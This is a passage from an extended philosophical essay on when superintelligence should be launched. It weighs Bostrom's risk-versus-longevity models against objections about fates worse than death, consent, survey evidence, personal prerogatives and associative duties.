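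Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing a date in advance. In another version of the model, the decision-maker considers seven starting levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk, for example, fails 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In one scenario, this delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years at a slightly higher risk. The gains are small partly because the tests are crude and rarely distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. Tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

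Bostrom warns that pauses may go badly in practice. A pause that starts too early may use up the public's patience before pausing would do much good. Work may move to less careful countries or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to spend its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts such leads at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater danger of bureaucracy and secret military work. A worldwide ban might prevent the military work, but it could be hard to end, and enforcing it might require alarming powers. He gives no probabilities for any of this, and he says much less about what could go wrong without a pause. He does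 not claim that his models support a particular policy.

### Fates worse than death

In Bostrom's models, the worst outcome is that everyone dies. Several readers objected that superintelligence could do worse, for instance if the people who controlled it kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Medicine that can give people 1,400 good years could presumably also prolong their suffering for that long.

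Another reader defended Bostrom on the grounds that slavery and torture belong with the "arcane" considerations he sets aside, but this is hard to accept because neither is exotic. Bostrom himself mentions that a badly designed superintelligence might not kill everyone, but he argues that this means people could tolerate an even higher probability of building one.

These fates are easy to add to the rule. Suppose every failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good. The loss from a failure would then be twice as large as in Bostrom's model, which would halve the threshold. At the real death rate it would fall from 6% to 3%, and the threshold for launching now or never would fall from 97% to 49%. If only one failure in ten ended that way, the 6% threshold would barely change. So the objection is serious for anyone who thinks such outcomes are a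 large share of the failures, or would be many times worse than a good life is good.

The benefits may also be less widely shared than Bostrom assumes. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average at a risk of up to 77%. But nine in ten people would bear that risk without gaining any years.

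### Other ways to live longer

Ordinary medicine may also be able to cure ageing, without superintelligence. Each medical advance brings m₀ closer to m₁, and if the two were equal, a person who cared only about length of life would wait for as long as safety kept improving. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. For them, waiting fifty years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

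He also calculates what would happen if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 just as the system became available. With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause rises from about 6 years to 18 at a discount rate of 3%, and to 34 at 1.5%. With a starting risk of 20% and a discount rate of 3%, the best pause stays at 1.3 years, because impatient people still want the better life they expect after the launch.

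One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in ordinary longevity research is, although he admits that one could change his conclusions considerably. He models the progress of safety research in great detail but includes longevity research only as a check on his results. Other readers asked about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

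Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity research would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing cryonic methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Longevity research has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. AI that falls short of superintelligence could speed up that research, which he counts as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill a great many people while they wait. If people could be made safe from both ageing and such disasters, he wrote, even a view that counts only people now alive would favour much slower and more cautious development of AI.

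## What existing people want, and whether they have agreed to the risk

Bostrom's models maximise the years that existing people live, adjusted for how good those years are. If favouring existing people means respecting their wishes instead, the best pace for AI depends on what they want, and they may want things that a longer life would not give them. For example, a patient may want to stop chemotherapy so that he is well enough to dance at his daughter's wedding. A doctor who stops the treatment is still on his side, even if she knows that six more months of it would give him the longest life.

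### The argument over what people care about

Several readers raised this objection in comments on Bostrom's paper. One wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. The reader also complained that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's opinion, because in the models a planner decides when to operate. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. His paper allows for the love between parents and children, but not for the wish that humanity continue after everyone now alive is dead.

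The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubted that this wish is strong. He argued, in effect, that people save too little even for their own old age and are having fewer children than ever. He also argued that political debate is nearly all about the living, and that even climate policy, an apparent exception, has not stopped emissions from rising, because voters like cheap fuel. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on climate change or nuclear waste, and leave their debts to the next generation.

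Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A woman who doesn't want children may still be very glad that other people have them, and a driver who cares about the climate of 2150 does almost nothing for it by leaving his own car at home. But Barnett and Bostrom are surely right that people care much more about themselves than about strangers in the far future. If they cared equally about both, they would live very differently.

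A critic replied to Bostrom that people can care less about future people and still mind if humanity goes extinct, even if everyone now alive ends their days happily. That seems right, and it matters because Bostrom's calculations give no weight to the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible people equally. That may be true, but it doesn't show that this wish should have no weight.

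Even a modest concern for the future changes the results a lot. Another reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In one case, the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At Bostrom's death rate, that sacrifice lengthens the wait from eight months to almost eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. At the real death rate, the wait goes from eleven years to about 36, or somewhat less after accounting for ageing.

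### Why it matters to us that others live on

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we depend on the future of humanity more than we notice. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures that became his book *Death and the Afterlife*, he uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after our own deaths. He imagines someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after she dies. The asteroid won't shorten her life, but hardly anyone in her position would be indifferent to it. Much of what she does would also seem less worth doing. If she works on a cure for cancer, success may be decades away, and most of the patients it would help will never live.

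Her horror might come only from knowing that her family and friends will die young. To rule out this explanation, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live to old age, but no one will come after them. James describes a world of apathy and despair. Scheffler doesn't insist on the details, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in many of their activities, from reforming institutions to writing books, and perhaps even in the pleasure of a good meal. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture.

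Everyone now alive will die before very long, and world leaders do not treat this as an emergency. Universal infertility would be a catastrophe, although it would kill nobody. Scheffler infers from this contrast that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

Scheffler considers some less flattering explanations. One is that people in the infertile world are only in shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to last. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have gained confidence in their activities. Another is that people would merely worry about who will look after them in old age. He replies that a supply of robot carers would not make them calm about the end of the human race.

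These replies appeal to what readers find credible, and some readers disagree. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. Scheffler himself accepts that close friendships and relief from pain would still matter. People might turn to projects that don't depend on future generations and live about as well as before, while still thinking it a terrible pity that nobody would come after them.

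If Scheffler is even partly right, partiality towards the living is itself a reason for caution. Someone who cares only about her contemporaries must care about what matters to them, which includes there being people in 2200. The wrinkle treatment in the earlier example, which ends humanity long after our deaths, would then take something from us too, at least if we knew about it. A successor species might not make up for the loss. Scheffler thinks that non-human persons could offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that we would find them just as good.

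It is less clear how much caution the argument supports. An AI that killed everyone at once would leave no demoralised survivors. Scheffler can answer that we care about more than our own experiences, as the asteroid example shows. But he compares the future of humanity with deaths at about eighty, to which most of us are resigned, whereas the gain Bostrom considers is 1,400 years of life. If a woman values humanity's survival as much as forty more years of her own life, then at the real death rate she should still launch once the risk is down to about 6%. That threshold falls to 3% only if she values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years.

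Bostrom's defenders could say that people are resigned to death only because they have never had an alternative. Scheffler could partly reply that people in his imagined infertile world also know that nothing can be done, yet they are not resigned.

### What surveys show

Surveys on extinction give some support to both sides. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Far fewer additional people die between the second and third, so anyone who finds that difference greater must care about something besides the number of deaths,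 such as the loss of humanity's future.

The researchers put versions of this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people infertile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the question mentions the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
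| It kills people, and the future would otherwise be extremely good | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version is close to Scheffler's example, but most people still thought the first 80% was the worse step. In the American sample, the rise from 19% to 29% could be chance. This result counts against the idea that most people regard the end of humanity as incomparably worse than anything else. It doesn't refute Scheffler, because people can think the final step is smaller and still find it dreadful. A short reminder of the long-term consequences doubled the share who thought the final step was worse in both countries, which fits his view that we take the future for granted until someone asks us to imagine losing it.

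*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In three of them, with 143 to 251 participants each, about two-thirds called extinction within a century bad, about a quarter called it neither good nor bad, and the rest called it good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

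People gave preventing extinction a lower priority when they had to compare it with other problems. In one American group, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When a different group ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought extinction would need to be 30% likely this century for preventing it to be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

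Those percentages don't show how much risk people would accept, since a family can refuse to live with a 5% chance of a house fire without making fire safety the most important thing in its life. The answers also change easily. The median fell from 20% to 9.5% when participants first considered a threat to a single city of a million people, although they still wanted to divide resources in much the same way. The samples came from online panels, and the researchers did not closely examine how far people favour those alive now. The studies show that most people care about extinction, but they don't show how many years of their own lives people would give up to prevent it.

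Voters may also fear something without acting on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). They may not care, as the title suggests, or they may think their vote can't do anything about the risk. They may also have given the pollster an answer they don't ordinarily believe.

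American opinion on the speed of AI is clearer. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% were satisfied with the pace.

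People can call the pace of AI too fast for their own sake, so this result doesn't show that they want to protect future generations. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver from Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving lorries will take his job. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A young woman who cared only about her own lifespan could also call the pace too fast, since she has time to wait for safer AI. And the question about speed did not ask people to choose between a lower risk and an earlier cure. The poll is good evidence that most Americans are not asking companies to hurry on their behalf. It doesn't show what they would give up for a slower pace, or what people want in other countries, such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

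In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI without proper safeguards was likely to do significant harm to humanity. The wording matters here too, because hardly anyone proposes to build AI without such safeguards.

### Asking before risking everyone's life

Even a good bet can wrong people who never agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks first, whereas AI companies, Häggström points out, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

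*Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, applies this to the models of optimal timing. Its guess is that ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would not say 95%, or even 1%, and would think you were mad. Launching anyway, on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, would be a form of paternalism. The guess may be wrong, and people's answers would probably depend on the details. For example, a comment on *My hobby running deranged surveys* notes that more people want a much longer life when the question guarantees good health. If nobody knows what risk people would accept, that is a reason to ask them.

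Häggström does not want to give everyone a veto, which would amount to a complete ban. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that anything less isn't informed consent, because it gives individuals no right to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum.

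If 70% of people voted for a launch, about 2.5 billion would still not have agreed to it. A majority can authorise a risk, but it can't consent for the people who voted no. Majority approval is usually enough because people who lose a vote, on taxes for example, can campaign to reverse it. If a launch killed everyone, those who voted against it would have no chance to reverse the decision.

We endanger one another all the time without asking. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of driving to work and passing on the flu, and concludes that putting others at risk cannot be wrong in itself. But a single drive carries a tiny risk, and the pedestrians it endangers also benefit from driving, through ambulances and deliveries. A launch with a 6% risk of catastrophe would mean about 500 million expected deaths. If the benefits to each person matter, as they seem to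 with driving, a majority has a much better claim to impose the risk on people who would gain from taking it. A sick objector might be better off if she lost the vote, but a healthy 20-year-old who wants to wait ten years for a safer system probably would not be.

The difficulty is greater for children. Parents can agree to dangerous heart surgery for a child who will otherwise die, but not for a healthy child because her grandfather needs the surgeon to practise. A ten-year-old will probably not need a cure for ageing for decades, so her parents can hardly accept a hasty launch for her sake. About three in ten people alive are also under eighteen, so if a solid majority means two-thirds of the whole population and children don't vote, about 95% of adults would have to agree. Häggström must either count only adults or let parents vote for their children.

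Any vote would also have to be on a specific level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the benefits of AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

### Whether waiting needs consent too

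Häggström wants a majority to approve the launch, but he does not ask for the same approval before a delay. An 80-year-old man with a failing heart could object that nobody asked him about waiting either. If faster AI could save many of the people who now die each year, a delay determines what happens to them, just as a launch would determine what happens to everyone.

One answer is that we need people's consent to do something to them, but not to leave them as they are. A surgeon, for example, needs permission to operate but not to decline to operate. This argument works quite well for a company that decides not to build superintelligence, because the company didn't cause the diseases that superintelligence might have cured. It works less well for a government that stops other people from building it. The government is more like an official who confiscates a dying woman's medicine, which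 is doing something to her even if the disease is what kills her.

But suppose that the only factory that can make her medicine might explode and destroy the town. She may risk her own life as she likes, but her neighbours can surely object to her risking theirs. Yet if the chance of an explosion were one in a billion, it would be monstrous to close the factory and let her die. So the consent of the people at risk matters, but so do the size of the risk and how much others would lose if it were avoided.

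That also makes a long ban hard to impose without a mandate. If a launch needs majority support because it decides whether people live or die, so does an eighty-year ban, which would outlast almost every adult now alive. Polls finding that people think AI is moving too fast don't show that support, since someone can want AI development to slow down without wanting it to stop for eighty years.

There may be no majority for either speeding up or slowing down AI. A short delay is then the safer default, because the survivors can end it the next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The delay is still irreversible for people who die during it, so the case for it has to be made again as time passes. A pause that expired unless voters renewed it would give the old and the ill a regular chance to argue against it. It would also reduce the danger, which worries Bostrom, that a temporary ban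 becomes permanent because nobody gets round to lifting it.

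## Personal prerogatives and how much they can permit

Most people who affect the pace of AI do so by taking a job, buying a subscription or signing a petition, usually for reasons of their own. A prerogative would permit this even when another choice would do more good. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposed a rule for how far such a permission goes. The rule lies between egoism and consequentialism, the view that people must always do whatever has the best results overall.

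Let M be the number of times more weight a person may give to her own interests than to anyone else's. Suppose she prefers to do P, although A would be better overall. She may do P as long as

loss to others from P instead of A ≤ M × cost to her of A instead of P.

P has to pass this test against every better alternative. The rule is consequentialism if M is 1 and egoism if M is infinite. As with any prerogative, the agent may also choose the best act.

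Suppose a plumber is about to leave for a week's holiday. If he repaired the heating in a block of flats instead, he would spare the tenants a total of 56 cold days. A cold day is as bad for a tenant as a lost day of holiday is for him, and M is 10. The tenants' gain from the whole week's work would be only eight times his loss, so he need not give up the week. But if the first day's work would spare them 20 of those cold days, their gain from that day would be 20 times his loss, so he must do that day's work before he leaves. The other six days would spare them 36 cold days, only six times his loss, so he may take those days off.

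Scheffler calls the mathematical precision "wholly artificial", but he thinks ordinary morality relies on such rough weightings. M resembles the partiality weight but applies only to what is at stake for the person acting, including her projects and commitments. Like a preference for one's family or country, it therefore can't justify favouring all existing people simply because they exist now.

### The personal point of view

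Scheffler's case for the permission starts from the fact that people care about their own work, friends and plans far more than an impartial observer would. A morality for human beings has to take account of this. It could count the pain of abandoning a cherished project as a loss when adding up the results, which consequentialists can accept. Or it could release people from the demand to always do what is best. Scheffler thinks the second response is at least as reasonable as the first, and that this is enough to support some prerogative, though not to show that every sound morality must include one.

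In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1984) finds a gap in this argument. People often fail to act for the greater good, but it doesn't follow that they are permitted to. If it did, anything people were going to do anyway would be permissible. Kagan suggests two ways to fill the gap, though he isn't sure that either works. Perhaps a demand that people could hardly bring themselves to obey isn't a genuine moral requirement. Or perhaps close relationships and lasting commitments are valuable, and people can have them only if morality leaves them some freedom.

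Riedener defends a similar idea about commitments in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, arguing that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

The appeal to commitments seems the better of Kagan's two suggestions, but it protects some plans more than others. Kagan discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's comparison of a bad headache with an ambition to become a first-rate pianist. Everyone has a reason to want the headache to stop, but other people have little reason to care whether the pianist practises. A patient's tumour is like the headache, while an engineer's wish to be the one who builds the first superintelligence is like the pianist's ambition. A prerogative may be the only moral support for the engineer's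 wish.

### Refusing help and doing harm

Kagan also noticed that Scheffler's rule seems to permit killing for money. Most people think you don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing the money would be a two-hundredth as bad for you as dying, M must be at least 200 to let you keep it. But an M that high also lets you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. The rule treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the size of the losses, which is the same in both, and not on who causes them. An M small enough to forbid killing your uncle would also require you to pay to save the stranger.

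Scheffler replied, in an essay added to the revised edition of his book, that someone who kills for $10,000 also gets horror, guilt and perhaps prison, so he gives up little by refraining. Similarly, feeding people in a distant famine costs a great deal of money, whereas not posting them poisoned food costs nothing. A rule that excuses people from large sacrifices can therefore excuse those who don't feed the hungry without excusing poisoners. But this reply seems to give the most freedom to people without a conscience. Scheffler adds that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be dreadful, but he admits that no single murder would bring it about.

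A more thorough repair is what Scheffler calls a "no-harm" prerogative. It lets people give their own interests extra weight when they decide whether to help others, but not when they would be harming someone for their own ends. He included this limit in his doctoral dissertation but then dropped it, because he had come to think that any reason for it would also be a reason to forbid harming one person to prevent greater harm to others, and he could find no good rationale for forbidding that. He later decided that some reasons for the limit don't support the wider ban. For example, a ban on harming is easier to teach and obey than a duty to prevent harm, but that is no reason to forbid a harm that would have the best results. He leaves open whether the limit is ultimately justified. Most people will still want it, since without it the prerogative could permit harming others for personal gain.

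Ways of hastening AI fall on both sides of this line. Someone who launches a system with a substantial chance of killing everyone is like the person who posts the poisoned food, because he exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. Someone who declines to do safety research, or to campaign for a slower pace, only refuses to help.

Chip designers, investors and customers are harder to classify. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* appeals to the ordinary idea of causation, on which we might blame an arms trader for a murder but not everyone in the supply chains that made it possible. By that standard, an engineer who trains the most capable models is more like the trader, and a student who pays for a chatbot is more like a supplier of packing crates. We need some such distinction because nearly everything we do has distant effects that include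 somebody's death. If all these effects counted as harming, people who think harming is worse than failing to help could hardly do anything.

The no-harm limit leaves prerogatives little room to justify speeding up AI. People need a prerogative only for acts that aren't best overall, so they don't need one to favour a launch that would be best counting everyone equally. If a launch wouldn't be best and would seriously endanger other people, the limit forbids it. Prerogatives may excuse people who do nothing to make AI slower or safer, but they can't excuse someone who speeds it up at the risk of other people's lives.

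This protection covers existing people better than future ones, because it is unclear whether preventing someone's conception harms them. The wrinkle treatment may harm nobody in this sense. If so, whether a person may use it depends entirely on M.

### How large M would have to be

Mogensen's talk *What does the future ask of us?* (2019) presents the argument of his paper "Moral demands and the far future". He uses Bostrom's estimate, which assumes that the earth stays habitable for another billion years with at least a billion people alive at any time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, a hundred times the 100 trillion used so far. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

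Suppose you could lower the risk by slightly more than that, but only by giving up your own life. Under Scheffler's rule, you may refuse only if M is more than 100 million. With 100 trillion future lives, M would still have to be about a million. Mogensen describes such weights as "beyond obscene". M applies to small sacrifices as well as large ones, so if losing a finger is a thousandth as bad as dying, an M of 100 million would let someone keep a finger rather than save 100,000 lives.

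M would have to be even larger if humanity might settle other planets or if future minds might run on computers. Bostrom gives those possibilities only a 1% chance and still finds that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. No M that anyone would accept for other purposes is anywhere near large enough to offset this.

Those figures assume that happy future lives add value. Mogensen argues that the future is still enormously important even if only preventing miserable lives matters. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills small children, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, about 31 billion of 10¹⁶ future people would have it. But someone who cares only about preventing miserable lives has good reason to fear a future in which AI causes suffering, and no reason to regret it if later generations never exist.

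A defender of ordinary morality could cite the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who says that morality asks so much of us because we live in a constant emergency, in which rich people can always help others in desperate need. Mogensen answers with an economic model of saving in which everyone in each generation is equally well off, capital earns 4% a year, and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. If a given percentage rise in consumption is equally good for rich and poor, each generation should save 1 − 0.1/4 of its output, or about 97%. People in that world would have to save nearly all of what they produce even though there is no emergency.

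Economists can lower the figure by giving more weight to equality, since later generations will be richer. But then rich people today would owe even more to today's poor.

Another defence is that people need only do their fair share. The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks nobody should have to sacrifice more because others refuse to help. Mogensen points out that this can make the demands of saving for the future heavier, because our savings do the most good if every later generation also saves. Murphy's view works better for the pace of AI. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each might lose little, whereas a company that stopped alone could lose its business and achieve very little. But a fair share of a joint slowdown could still include the deaths of patients waiting for new treatments, and dividing the work among more companies doesn't reduce those deaths.

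These patients also matter to a dispute about what makes a moral view demanding. The philosopher David Sobel objects that people who call utilitarianism too demanding count the burdens it places on helpers but overlook the burdens other views place on those who go without help. Mogensen replies that people who never exist are not deprived of anything. When we prioritise the far future over present needs, the burden falls on people we could have helped now. A delay in AI likewise burdens people with fatal illnesses, who may die without having done or refused anything.

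### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill accept for the sake of argument that people have prerogatives, and argue that the size of the future overrides the smaller ones. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and any personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
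2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option close to the best.

A side-constraint forbids treating people in certain ways, such as torturing them, even for a good end. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some constraints may be absolute, and that a parent may always be free to save her own child. Their opening premise concerns smaller freedoms. They point out that in a war, people may lose the freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families or even avoid serious danger.

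For the claim about today's decisions, they rely mainly on charity and careers. A donor who has already decided to give away $1,000 makes no further sacrifice by giving it to a group that protects the far future. They are less confident about how much people must give in total, but they think rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit. This argument works much better for the donor than for a man who will die if AI arrives late, because his interest in staying alive is not minor. However, launching a dangerous system may well violate a side-constraint, which would be a reason against launching it.

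In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the idea that high stakes settle what we ought to do. He uses a well-known example in which Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. If enough people are watching, their lost enjoyment might add up to more than his pain. Yet most people think we ought to rescue him, and at the very least we may. So a huge total of value doesn't always create a duty to produce it.

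One could reply that rescuing Jones has the better result, however many people are watching. Mogensen answers by imagining a series of choices. It would be better to relieve slightly milder pain in a much larger group than to relieve Jones, and better still to relieve even milder pain in an even larger group. The series eventually reaches a vast number of annoyed football fans. He thinks that if each option in such a series is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, but that the same need not hold for "ought to be done rather than".

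Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would excuse too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could improve any other person's prospects only a little, yet he may still have had a duty to go. They concede that nobody in their examples gives up a chance to save many identified people. Slowing AI may mean giving up such a chance, since some of the people who would die during a delay are already in hospital. But a hasty launch that carries a 6% risk of death is also a serious threat to everybody on earth. Mogensen's example therefore gives much more support to someone who doubts that she must lower the risk by one in a hundred million than to someone who wants to raise it by 6%.

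Greaves and MacAskill treat prerogatives as exceptions to a general duty to do good. In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", the philosopher Charlotte Unruh denies that there is such a general duty. On her view, we must help others often enough, but we have latitude in how we do it and need no excuse for choosing less than the best. She adds that if helping present people and helping future people both go beyond our duty, it is unclear what difference the size of the future makes.

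Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, tests personal prerogatives with the case of a drowning stranger. Your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard, and you would give up nothing by pressing it. Refusing to press it because you are personally committed to music would be indecent. If a second button would support the arts, and only one of the two will work, some people may think that you could choose the arts. But if the first button would prevent a genocide instead of saving one stranger, you plainly may not choose the arts.

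The example is a strong objection to unlimited latitude. It applies less well to delaying AI, where protecting the future may mean that a sick person loses his life. Chappell also argues that good people want to act well, not just do the least that duty requires. Someone might have more reason to choose the option that is best for the future even without a duty to choose it. This point is hard to dispute, but in making it Chappell concedes a good deal to Unruh, since we can't blame people for everything they could have done better.

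### A patient, a researcher and an executive

Suppose a woman of fifty with motor neurone disease has about two years to live, and launching superintelligence a year sooner would save her but raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That added risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even if the earlier launch prevented all 62 million other deaths that year, the net expected loss would be about 21 million lives. Her own survival could justify the launch only if M, the weight she may give her own life relative to a stranger's, were about 21 million, even without counting future people. If she has only a one-in-a-million chance of influencing the date, her expected gain and the expected loss to others both shrink a millionfold, so M has to be just as large.

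But nobody should blame her for wanting the cure or asking for it. If she signs a petition, she tells others what is at stake for her, and someone else still has to weigh that against the interests of those others. For the same reason, a plaintiff may argue her own side in court but may not judge the case.

It would also be outrageous to demand that she spend her last months campaigning for a delay. Suppose her campaign would lower catastrophe risk by one in a hundred million. This would save about 83 existing lives and a million future ones in expectation, so on Scheffler's rule she may refuse only if M is very large. A limit on how much morality can require anyone to sacrifice, however many lives are at stake, better explains her freedom to refuse. Greaves and MacAskill leave room for such a limit, which lets her refuse to help but wouldn't let her launch the system herself.

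A young researcher has three job offers, from a company training the most capable AI models, an AI safety institute and a hearing-aid maker. She expects her safety work to lower catastrophe risk by one in a billion, which is worth about eight existing lives and 100,000 future ones. The institute pays badly and she would find the work dull, which over her career would be as bad for her as losing one of her remaining forty years. If only existing people count, she needs an M of about 330 to justify turning the institute down. That isn't much more than the 200 that lets someone keep $10,000 while a stranger dies. If future people count too, she needs an M of 4 million.

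On Unruh's view, she may make hearing aids, provided she helps others often enough in her life. Chappell would presumably say that the institute is the better choice. If she liked both jobs equally, it is hard to see how she could object. The job at the AI company is harder to defend. If her work there would bring a dangerous launch closer, she would be contributing to the danger, not just failing to reduce it. She might answer that somebody else will take the job if she doesn't, but an arms trader could say the same. If she believes instead that she would make the company's models safer, she is no longer relying on a prerogative, and her defence depends on whether she is right.

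The executive has a finished system with a 6% chance of killing everyone, or about 500 million expected deaths. A launch would make him rich and famous, and it might also cure his own cancer. None of this comes close to justifying the risk, even with an M in the millions, and the no-harm limit rules it out anyway. Unruh's latitude doesn't help him, because it concerns how much we must do for others. He will probably say that he is acting for the world's patients and not for himself. That is a better argument, but it is a claim about what they are owed or what would be best, not about his freedom to live his own life. (Whether his company has prerogatives of its own is a separate matter.)

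An executive couldn't appeal to a personal prerogative to hold back a safe AI system unless launching it would require a great sacrifice from him. If he withheld a system with a one-in-a-billion risk to protect the sales of an older product, he would be letting patients die to avoid a small loss to himself.

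## Duties that come from relationships

An associative duty can require people to favour someone, whereas a prerogative only permits it. Lange (2022) notes in *The ethics of partiality* that, on most accounts, breaking such a duty wrongs the person it is owed to. So if the AI researcher whose father has Alzheimer's disease owes him such a duty and breaks it, the father in particular can complain.

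In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) observes that ordinary morality expects you to sacrifice more for your brother than for a stranger. If you can help only one of them, you may have to help your brother, even when the stranger's need is more urgent. Many people think relationships matter when harming people as well as when helping them. If a runaway trolley must hit either the driver's brother or a stranger, they think the driver should steer towards the stranger.

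But people may usually favour their relatives much more than they have to. *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* gives the example of a parent who can buy her child an expensive present, or buy a cheaper one and send the difference to a charity for children in extreme poverty. Most people would accept either choice. She may therefore give her own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times the weight of a poor stranger's, but she doesn't have to. Similarly, the researcher's father can't demand that much weight for his own welfare.

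Because she owes the duty to her father, he can usually release her from it. If he would rather she spent her career making AI safe for his grandson, she does him no wrong by agreeing. (Late in his illness he may no longer be able to make that choice.)

### Where the duties come from

Scheffler's own explanation, in the later essay "Relationships and Responsibilities", starts from what it means to value a relationship, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* sets out. We have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, and part of valuing a friendship this way is treating the friend's needs as reasons to act. A man who said he treasured a friend but saw no reason to visit him in hospital wouldn't really treasure him. So anyone with good reason to value a relationship also has good reason to think it brings duties, whether or not they chose the relationship.

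The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Suppose your neighbours start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town, including you, a member. The group would do you good, so you have reason to value it, but you do nothing wrong by staying at home. Scheffler could answer that being declared a member doesn't put you in a relationship. He would then need to say what a relationship is, and his answer would affect whether everyone now alive has one with everyone else.

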